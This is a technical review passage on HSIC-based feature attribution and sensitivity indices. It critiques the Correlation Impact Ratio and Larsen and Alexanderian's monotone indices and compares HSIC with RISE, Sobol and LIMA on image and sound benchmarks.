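Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, criticise HSIC and centred kernel alignment (CKA) because they "lack natural upper bounds", which makes scores hard to compare across scales. This is incorrect for CKA, which is the normalised index R² under another name. Raw HSIC has no bound with an unbounded kernel such as the linear one, but it can't exceed 1 with Gaussian or equality kernels. The criticism still applies to raw HSIC in a weaker sense, because the largest value a feature can reach depends on its kernel and distribution, but normalisation solves that problem.

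They propose the Correlation Impact Ratio (CIR) as a bounded alternative. Writing δ for the difference between the mean of the feature and the mean of the output, their formula for a single feature simplifies to

CIR = δ² / (2 Var(X) + 2 Var(Y) + δ²)

CIR lies between 0 and 1, but it contains no covariance or other term that depends on which feature value occurs with which output, so shuffling the feature among the rows leaves it unchanged. It is 0 whenever the feature and the output both have mean zero, even if they are identical. It can also be high when they are independent, for example 0.96 if both have variance 1 and their means differ by 10. Sengupta and colleagues claim that CIR is zero under independence and rises with the squared correlation, which doesn't follow from this formula. They may have used a different calculation in their experiments, since they describe the statistics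 as covariance-based.

In a reported stability test on images of handwritten digits, the top ten features by the proposed score were the same in every run, whereas HSIC with a linear kernel had an average overlap of 0.70. This doesn't show which ranking is better, because a score made only of means and variances could be very stable without measuring dependence.

Sengupta and colleagues also object that methods such as SHAP and HSIC misrank correlated features and require computationally intensive perturbations. HSIC over a dataset needs only the recorded predictions, not perturbations. The objection about correlated features is fair if the aim is to find which features the model uses, but it applies equally to squared correlation, which gives X_2 the score ρ² in the first example.

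### Indices that cannot fall when a feature is added

Larsen and Alexanderian want a score that never decreases as a group of features grows. Like Da Veiga, they multiply kernels of the form 1 + k0, and for k0 they use a Gaussian kernel centred for the feature's own distribution. They prove that, even if the inputs are correlated,

HSIC(X_A, Y) ≤ HSIC(X_B, Y) whenever group B contains group A

This is because adding 1 to each feature's kernel puts the constant function 1 into that feature's RKHS, with norm 1. Any function in the RKHS of the smaller group A, multiplied by the constant 1 for each new feature, is therefore also in the RKHS of the larger group B, with the same norm. An orthonormal basis for A's RKHS thus extends to one for B's. Since HSIC is a sum of squared covariances over such a basis, the sum for B includes every term in the sum for A and possibly more.

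Their first-order index is F_i = HSIC(X_i, Y) / HSIC(X, Y), where X is all the inputs together. Their total index, T_i, has the same formula as Da Veiga's, 1 − HSIC(X_~i, Y) / HSIC(X, Y). Both lie between 0 and 1 because no group of inputs can have a larger HSIC than the full set. F_i is the share of the full HSIC that feature i reaches alone, and T_i is the share lost when feature i is left out.

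### Credit for an ignored feature

The total Sobol index is zero for a feature that the model ignores. The total HSIC index doesn't have this property when features are correlated. The basis for the full set contains functions of X_i alone, functions of the other features alone, and products of the two, so

HSIC(X, Y) = HSIC(X_~i, Y) + HSIC(X_i, Y) + (a sum of squares from the products)

Dividing by HSIC(X, Y) gives T_i ≥ F_i, so any feature that depends on the output, even if only through its correlation with another feature, has a positive total index.

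The example Y = X_1 can be worked out by hand with two fair bits that have correlation ρ. The products contribute nothing here, so the first-order and total HSIC indices are equal. They are 1/(1 + ρ²) for X_1 and ρ²/(1 + ρ²) for X_2. For ρ = 0.8, which means that the bits agree in 90 per cent of the rows, the scores are:

| Score | X_1 (used) | X_2 (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised HSIC | 1 | 0.64 |
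| First-order Sobol | 1 | 0.64 |
| Total Sobol | 0.36 | 0 |
| First-order HSIC index | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Total HSIC index | 0.61 | 0.39 |

As ρ approaches 1, both HSIC indices approach one half for each feature. The total Sobol index approaches zero for both features, including the one the model uses, because each bit then nearly determines the other. A total Sobol index of zero means that the remaining features determine the output, which can happen even if the model uses that feature.

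Larsen and Alexanderian state that their indices include correlation-based effects, so the credit for X_2 follows from the definition. But they also write that the total indices identify important inputs "without being misled by shared variability", which is not true if an important input is one the model uses.

### The portfolio test

Their main example with correlated inputs is a portfolio model with five normal inputs of mean 0 and variance 1:

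Y = 20X_1 + 16X_2 + 12X_3 + 10X_4 + 4X_5

A parameter ρ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the correlations. X_1 has correlation 0.5ρ with X_2, 0.5ρ with X_3 and 0.8ρ with X_5, while X_3 has correlation 0.3ρ with X_5. X_4 is independent of the rest. Larsen and Alexanderian estimated the indices at 21 values of ρ, using n = 2,000 samples for each value.

X_1 had the highest HSIC indices throughout. X_5 started as the least influential input, but its total index rose with ρ and passed those of X_3 and X_4 when ρ was close to 1. The total Sobol indices, which they cite from earlier work by Hart and Gremaud, instead made X_4 appear dominant and X_5 negligible. Because the model is linear and the inputs are normal, one can calculate the Sobol indices exactly. At ρ = 1 they are:

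| Input | Coefficient | Correlation with Y | First-order Sobol | Total Sobol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 20 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.009 |
| X_2 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.020 |
| X_3 | 12 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.026 |
| X_4 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.061 |
| X_5 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.0006 |

X_5 ranks higher under HSIC than under total Sobol indices, which is consistent with its correlation with the output being slightly higher than that of X_3. Most of that correlation comes from X_5's correlations with X_1 and X_3, which contribute 19.6 of its covariance of 23.6 with Y. Its own coefficient contributes the other 4. First-order Sobol indices also rank X_5 above X_3 and X_4, so the HSIC ranking of X_5 conflicts only with the total Sobol indices.

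To check the rankings, Larsen and Alexanderian fixed the lowest-ranked input at its mean and compared the resulting distribution of Y with the original, using 10 million samples. Fixing the input ranked lowest by HSIC, which was X_5 when ρ = 0 and X_4 when ρ = 1, hardly changed the distribution. When ρ = 1, fixing X_5, the input with the lowest total Sobol index, changed it substantially. They conclude that the total HSIC index is the better guide to which inputs one can fix.

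The result depends on what "fixing" means. Larsen and Alexanderian say the comparison is with the conditional distribution of the output. Conditioning on X_5 = 0 also restricts X_1 and X_3, which are correlated with X_5, and lowers the standard deviation of Y from 40.4 to 32.8. Conditioning on X_4 = 0 lowers it only to 39.2. This check measures how much information an input carries about the output, so it favours an index of dependence.

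One could instead simplify the model by deleting a term from the formula and leaving the other inputs as they are. Deleting 4X_5 gives a typical error of 4 in each output, and deleting 10X_4 gives a typical error of 10. Predicting the missing input from the others reduces the error for X_5 to about 1 but leaves the error for X_4 at 10. X_5, which has the lower total Sobol index, is therefore the better input to drop when the goal is to reproduce individual outputs.

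Larsen and Alexanderian report that the normalised index R² ranked the inputs in the same order as the new HSIC indices. In this test, the new kernels made the scores easier to interpret, as shares of a total, but did not change the ranking.

### Real correlations and many features

Larsen and Alexanderian also studied a cholera model whose output is the number of infected people over 300 weeks. They estimated the correlations between its parameters by fitting the model to synthetic data. Some were very strong, such as −0.95 between the rates of drinking highly infectious and less infectious bacteria. With 1,500 samples, the total HSIC indices differed noticeably from those for independent parameters. Both analyses ranked the rate of drinking highly infectious bacteria as important and the human birth and death rate as having little effect.

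The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, though. The correlated parameters had a joint normal distribution, while the independent ones were uniform within 10 per cent of their means, so the spread and shape of the distributions changed too.

With many features, the total index becomes harder to estimate because it compares the full set with the set missing one feature. Larsen and Alexanderian don't explain why the median heuristic failed in their high-dimensional tests. A likely cause is that random points in many dimensions are all about equally far apart. For 100 independent standard normal features, the squared distance between two rows is about 200, with a standard deviation of 28. A single Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance then gives most pairs a similarity between 0.57 and 0.65, so it hardly distinguishes similar rows from dissimilar ones.

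Their bandwidth rule may also conflict with their theorem. The proof requires each feature to keep the same kernel in every group, but they set the bandwidth to the median distance for the whole group, which grows as features are added. If the kernels change with the group, the theorem no longer guarantees that HSIC rises with the number of features or that the total index stays above zero.

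## How HSIC attributions perform in tests

Nobody knows the correct heat map for a deep network's prediction, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. They hide or reveal parts of the image in the heat map's order of importance and measure how quickly the network's output changes. Novello and colleagues tested HSIC this way on photographs, and later studies have used HSIC as a baseline on newer models.

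### Deletion, Insertion and μFidelity

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced Deletion and Insertion together with RISE. Deletion starts from the original image and replaces its pixels with a baseline, most important first, until none are left. If p_t is the class probability after t of T equal steps, then

Deletion = Σ_t (p_{t−1} + p_t) / (2T)

This is the area under the probability curve, or roughly the average probability over the sequence. A lower score is better because hiding the important pixels first should make the probability fall early. Insertion uses the same formula but starts from the baseline and reveals the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better.

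In the four-mask example, the output is 0.9 with both patches visible, 0.8 with only patch 1, 0.2 with only patch 2 and 0.1 with neither. HSIC ranks patch 1 first. Deleting in that order gives outputs of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and a Deletion score of 0.35. The reverse order scores 0.65. The Insertion scores are 0.65 for the HSIC order and 0.35 for the reverse.

μFidelity hides random groups of pixels instead of following the ranking. For each group u, it compares the sum of the group's scores with the drop in the output when the group disappears:

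μFidelity = Corr( Σ_{i in u} score_i , f(x) − f(x with u at the baseline) )

Novello and colleagues hide 20 per cent of the input each time. A value of 1 means the scores predict the drops perfectly, up to scale.

Deletion and Insertion depend only on the order of the scores, but μFidelity also depends on their relative sizes. This matters for HSIC because its scores tend to grow with the square of an effect. Patch 1 in the example changes the output seven times as much as patch 2, yet scores 96 times as high. Taking the square root of every score would leave Deletion and Insertion unchanged but could change μFidelity considerably.

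### The ImageNet test of 2022

Novello and colleagues explained predictions for 1,000 ImageNet photographs by ResNet50, VGG16, EfficientNet and MobileNetV2. All four are convolutional networks from 2019 or earlier, so the results describe models of that time. The results for ResNet50, with HSIC on its usual 7 by 7 grid, were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
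|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 ± 0.003 | 0.481 ± 0.011 | 0.187 ± 0.035 | 1.67 |
| HSIC, 764 masks | 0.106 ± 0.003 | 0.470 ± 0.011 | 0.202 ± 0.034 | 0.96 |
| RISE | 0.114 ± 0.004 | 0.554 ± 0.010 | 0.182 ± 0.034 | 8.43 |
| Total Sobol | 0.121 ± 0.003 | 0.370 ± 0.009 | 0.230 ± 0.034 | 5.25 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.185 ± 0.006 | 0.480 ± 0.010 | 0.104 ± 0.033 | 4.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 ± 0.005 | 0.386 ± 0.010 | 0.162 ± 0.033 | 1.02 |
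| SmoothGrad | 0.127 ± 0.005 | 0.379 ± 0.010 | 0.230 ± 0.032 | 0.06 |
| VarGrad | 0.134 ± 0.005 | 0.527 ± 0.010 | 0.021 ± 0.022 | 0.10 |

VarGrad resembles SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image instead of their mean.

HSIC had the best Deletion score of the black-box methods on all four networks, though its lead over RISE was small. On ResNet50, the class probability averaged about 10.5 per cent over the deletion sequence with HSIC and 11.4 per cent with RISE. RISE had a much larger lead on Insertion, scoring 55 per cent to HSIC's 48.

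Novello and colleagues write that HSIC also beat every method that uses the network's internals on Deletion, except on EfficientNet. Integrated Gradients was clearly ahead there, scoring 0.078 against HSIC's 0.094 (lower is better). In their table, SmoothGrad also scored better than HSIC on MobileNetV2, with 0.088 against 0.093, although the error bars overlap.

The μFidelity results don't separate the leading methods. On ResNet50, the error bars of HSIC, RISE, Sobol and SmoothGrad overlap. The highest value on any of the four networks was 0.23, a weak correlation. A method can also score well on one metric and poorly on another. VarGrad had the second-best Insertion score on ResNet50, behind RISE, but its μFidelity was indistinguishable from zero.

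HSIC with 764 masks was 8.8 times as fast as RISE and 5.5 times as fast as the Sobol method because it runs the network less often. Going from 764 to 1,536 masks added 0.71 seconds, or about 0.9 milliseconds per mask. At that rate, the 8.43 seconds RISE took would be enough for about 9,000 masks. The speed-up therefore depends on how many masks RISE needs.

One argument for using fewer masks is that HSIC's heat maps converged faster than those of its rivals in one experiment. Novello and colleagues also tracked the Deletion score as the number of network runs grew, using ResNet50 and 100 photographs, and found that HSIC's score was more stable than those of RISE and Sobol. In the main test, the extra 772 masks improved HSIC's Deletion score by only 0.001 and its Insertion score by only about 0.01.

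### Sharp and spread-out maps

Novello and colleagues attribute the split between the Deletion and Insertion results to the shape of the maps. A map scores well on Deletion if it picks out a small decisive region, because hiding that region makes the probability collapse at once. Insertion starts from a black image, where a small isolated region may not be enough for recognition. A more spread-out map also reveals secondary evidence early, which raises the curve. RISE's smooth, shifted masks make its maps more diffuse than HSIC's.

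A difference in Insertion score between two methods may reflect the resolution of their maps more than the statistic behind them. In a grid search on MobileNetV2, going from a 6 by 6 to a 10 by 10 grid improved HSIC's Deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened its Insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. That loss of 0.062 is larger than the 0.051 gap between RISE and HSIC on the same network in the main test.

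The object-detection test fits this explanation less well. Novello and colleagues explained detections by YOLOv4 on 1,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects:

| Measure | HSIC | D-RISE | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.088 | 0.074 | 0.070 |
| Insertion | 0.658 | 0.634 | 0.646 |
| μFidelity | 0.568 | 0.442 | 0.476 |
| Seconds per image | 34 | 155 | 192 |

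Here HSIC did worst on Deletion and best on Insertion, whereas on ImageNet it did better than RISE on Deletion and worse on Insertion. Differences in sharpness do not seem to explain this reversal. If they did, HSIC should have had the more diffuse maps here, but Novello and colleagues describe the maps of D-RISE and Kernel SHAP as often blurry.

HSIC was faster overall than D-RISE because it used only 764 samples, while D-RISE and Kernel SHAP used 5,000. Per sample, HSIC was slower, taking about 45 milliseconds to D-RISE's 31. The test doesn't show how D-RISE would have scored with 764 samples. However, when YOLOv4 labelled a zebra as a cat, D-RISE failed to highlight the real cat in the corner even with many samples and several grid sizes.

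### Newer models and equal numbers of masks

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, proposed a method called LIMA and compared it with HSIC and RISE. They gave HSIC and RISE 500 masks each, which removes the main difficulty in interpreting the 2022 comparison. Their models include transformers, which let distant parts of an image influence one another directly, and Mamba networks, which process the image as a sequence. CLIP, ImageBind and LanguageBind match images with text, and the last two also handle sound.

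The table gives the HSIC result before the slash and the RISE result after it. It covers only inputs that the model classified correctly or, for the face datasets, one test image per person.

| Model and data | Deletion | Insertion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Convolutional networks* | | | |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.087 / 0.110 | 0.445 / 0.492 | 0.581 / 0.383 |
| CLIP with ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.066 / 0.072 | 0.357 / 0.403 | 0.437 / 0.336 |
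| Face recognition, Celeb-A | 0.115 / 0.144 | 0.569 / 0.570 | 0.553 / 0.415 |
| Face recognition, VGG-Face2 | 0.132 / 0.138 | 0.669 / 0.653 | 0.530 / 0.382 |
| Bird species, CUB-200-2011 | 0.065 / 0.067 | 0.684 / 0.719 | 0.344 / 0.237 |
| *Transformers and Mamba networks* | | | |
| CLIP with ViT-L, ImageNet | 0.157 / 0.162 | 0.440 / 0.535 | 0.323 / 0.324 |
| ImageBind, ImageNet | 0.188 / 0.153 | 0.441 / 0.470 | 0.341 / 0.346 |
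| LanguageBind, ImageNet | 0.103 / 0.115 | 0.407 / 0.475 | 0.413 / 0.276 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet | 0.190 / 0.195 | 0.525 / 0.618 | – |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 0.359 / 0.334 | 0.553 / 0.566 | – |
| Vision Mamba, ImageNet | 0.207 / 0.201 | 0.487 / 0.535 | – |
| MambaVision, ImageNet | 0.154 / 0.142 | 0.275 / 0.294 | – |
| ImageBind, sound | 0.089 / 0.078 | 0.142 / 0.195 | – |
| LanguageBind, sound | 0.090 / 0.080 | 0.227 / 0.288 | – |

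On convolutional networks, the 2022 pattern largely holds. HSIC has the better Deletion score in all five cases, and RISE has the better Insertion score in four. On transformers and Mamba networks, HSIC has the better Deletion score in only three of nine cases, and RISE has the better Insertion score in all nine. HSIC does best on μFidelity, where its score is clearly better in six of the eight cases and nearly tied in the other two. The tables give no error bars for these scores, so the smallest differences may be noise.

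With equal numbers of masks, HSIC is no faster than RISE. Explaining one ResNet-101 prediction took 0.90 seconds with HSIC and 0.84 with RISE, and for LanguageBind the times were 68.3 and 67.5 seconds. RISE also still scored better than HSIC on Insertion with only 500 masks. HSIC's maps may be more repeatable with that many masks, but a user who is satisfied with RISE at 500 masks wouldn't get the eightfold speed-up reported in 2022 by switching to HSIC.

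The evidence that HSIC takes less computation than total Sobol indices is stronger. In the sound experiments, Chen and colleagues masked parts of a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time. The Sobol method used 2,112 runs, which matches the N(d + 2) design with N = 32 on an 8 by 8 grid. On ImageBind, it scored 0.088 on Deletion and 0.143 on Insertion, nearly the same as HSIC's 0.089 and 0.142, but it took 20 seconds and HSIC took 5. On LanguageBind, HSIC was slightly better on both metrics and took 14 seconds, compared with 62 for Sobol.

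LIMA beat both HSIC and RISE on Deletion and Insertion in nearly every case. On ResNet-101, it scored 0.057 on Deletion and 0.654 on Insertion, using 1,660 network runs and 5 seconds. LIMA did better partly because it searches almost directly for good scores on these two metrics. It builds its ranking one region at a time, mainly by choosing regions that produce a strong response for the class when shown and a weak one when removed. On μFidelity, which LIMA doesn't target in this way, HSIC did better on ResNet-101, scoring 0.581 to LIMA's 0.420.

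In a photograph of a clownfish, the HSIC heat map located the fish well but failed the test, because LanguageBind's response did not rise as those regions appeared. The response did rise with LIMA's ranking, which included some of the surrounding background. In a photograph of a chameleon, a watermark caused the HSIC map to miss the animal, and the map also failed the test.

### Images that the model classified wrongly

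Chen and colleagues also explained wrong predictions. They asked each method to find evidence for the true class in an image that the model had assigned to another class, then measured Insertion for the true class. RISE scored higher than HSIC in all nine of their comparisons, often by a wide margin:

| Model and data | HSIC | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ViT-L, ImageNet | 0.106 | 0.183 |
| ImageBind, ImageNet | 0.218 | 0.224 |
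| LanguageBind, ImageNet | 0.086 | 0.150 |
| ResNet-101, birds | 0.145 | 0.224 |
| MobileNetV2, birds | 0.164 | 0.257 |
| EfficientNetV2-M, birds | 0.161 | 0.227 |
| ImageBind, sound | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| LanguageBind, sound | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| QuiltNet, lung tissue | 0.147 | 0.147 |

The two methods practically tied only on the lung images, a set of 1,000 errors by a medical model that matches images with text.

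HSIC scores don't show whether a patch raises or lowers the output, which is a likely reason for the gap. A misclassified image usually contains patches that support the wrong class and lower the model's output for the true one. HSIC gives these patches high scores because the output depends on them, so Insertion reveals them early, which keeps the output for the true class low. RISE ranks patches by the mean output when they are visible, so it puts the same patches last. One could test this explanation by giving each HSIC score the sign of the patch's mean effect.

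The same weakness can lower HSIC's scores on correctly classified images, though probably by less. Deletion and Insertion both rely on a high attribution score meaning support for the class, but HSIC measures only dependence.

### Agreement with RISE in a study of people

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used HSIC for a different purpose. They studied how well people understand the visual features inside six vision transformers. Participants saw example images that activate a feature, with RISE heat maps showing where it responds, and then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. A click scored well if it fell on a high value of that image's RISE map. The chance level was 0.5 and the maximum was 1.

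To check that the results did not depend on RISE, Colin and colleagues treated the highest point of each HSIC map as a click and scored it against the RISE map. The median scores for the six models ranged from 0.889 to 0.949, so the two methods usually placed a feature's strongest response in similar locations.

They then scored the participants' original clicks against HSIC maps:

| Model | Scored with RISE | Scored with HSIC |
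|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.738 |
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.692 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 |

ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S fell from second place to fourth. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.714 with a p-value of 0.111, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in nine. Six models are too few to establish Colin and colleagues' claim that the rankings are highly correlated.

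All six scores were lower with HSIC than with RISE, by 0.06 to 0.14. This doesn't mean HSIC is less accurate, because the participants had learned each feature from RISE maps, which may have drawn their clicks towards the areas RISE highlights. Agreement between the two methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both hide random parts of the image and could produce the same errors.

### What a masking test can show

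HSIC and the fidelity metrics both black out parts of an image and record the response, so the metrics can miss what HSIC misses. For example, if an important patch is already black, HSIC gives it a score of zero, and Deletion cannot expose the error because blacking out the patch changes nothing in that test either. Repeating the test with a different baseline could expose it.

The masked images used to compute HSIC only partly overlap with those used in the Deletion test. HSIC's random masks hide about half of the image, while Deletion starts with the whole image and hides a few patches at a time. Novello and colleagues point out that the first few steps of Deletion largely determine its score. A good Deletion score is therefore some evidence that a ranking computed from half-black images also holds for images close to the original photograph.

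But a method can also score well on Deletion without finding the right region. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that plain gradients and a variant, guided backpropagation, caused steep drops in a ResNet-18's confidence although their localization was close to random. It attributes the drops to grid-like patterns of deleted pixels that disrupt the prediction. RISE did well on both Deletion and localization.

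The ResNet-101 results of Chen and colleagues look similar. Integrated Gradients had the best Deletion score, 0.052, but the worst Insertion score, 0.148. Its map scatters importance over single pixels, and removing scattered pixels may disrupt a network's prediction wherever they are. With HSIC, the test removes compact blocks instead, so HSIC probably gains less from this effect. A comparison on Deletion alone may therefore understate its advantage over pixel-level gradient methods.

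Correlation metrics have a different problem on some recent models. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods on ten architectures, most of them transformers, using Faithfulness Correlation, a metric of the same kind as μFidelity. It did not test HSIC. The average score for every combination of model and method was between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for single images typically varied by 0.23. The paper explains that hiding an important region barely changes the output of a network that is robust to masking, which leaves almost no variation to correlate with the attribution scores.

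This can't be true of every transformer, since HSIC reached a μFidelity of 0.32 to 0.41 on CLIP, ImageBind and LanguageBind. The models differ, and the tests may also hide different amounts of the image. Before relying on such a score, one should check that masking changes the output at all.

Comparing heat maps with the outlines of objects avoids masking but has other problems. In tests by Nishankar and colleagues, using the same central blob for every image beat all the attribution methods on two common measures of overlap. The photographs mostly show one large object in the middle. A network may also rely on the background, as LanguageBind seems to have done with the clownfish, in which case a faithful map should extend beyond the object.

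### How much the kernel contributes

None of these tests changes only the output kernel, so none measures what HSIC gains by comparing whole distributions instead of means. HSIC differs from RISE in its kernel, mask shapes, centring and lack of a sign. It differs from the total Sobol index in its mask design and treatment of interactions.

In Fel's comparison on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, first-order Sobol indices had a Deletion score of 0.170 on ResNet50V2, and total indices had 0.121. With fair binary masks, HSIC with a linear kernel ranks patches exactly as the first-order index does. Even so, the difference between 0.170 and HSIC's 0.105 may not measure the benefit of the Gaussian kernel.

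However, the Sobol method uses gradually fading masks and estimates each index from only a small set of pairs, whereas HSIC uses every mask for every patch. Noise in the first-order estimates could account for much of the difference. The RISE result supports this explanation, because RISE also ranks patches by a mean output but uses every mask, and its Deletion score on ResNet50 was 0.114. A score based on means can evidently come close to HSIC without a Gaussian kernel.

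The missing experiment, a comparison of the Gaussian and linear kernels, would take little compute. For each photograph, one would use the 1,536 masks and outputs that HSIC already uses to compute a map with each kernel, then compare the maps' fidelity scores. Giving both maps the same signs would also show how much of HSIC's deficit on Insertion comes from ignoring the direction of an effect.

Even this experiment could undervalue the kernel, because Deletion and Insertion reward patches that push the class probability in one direction along a single sequence of images. A patch that makes the output more variable without changing its mean may have no effect in that sequence, even though HSIC correctly detects it. A direct test would hide and show each patch against many new random backgrounds and check whether the spread of the outputs changes as HSIC predicts.
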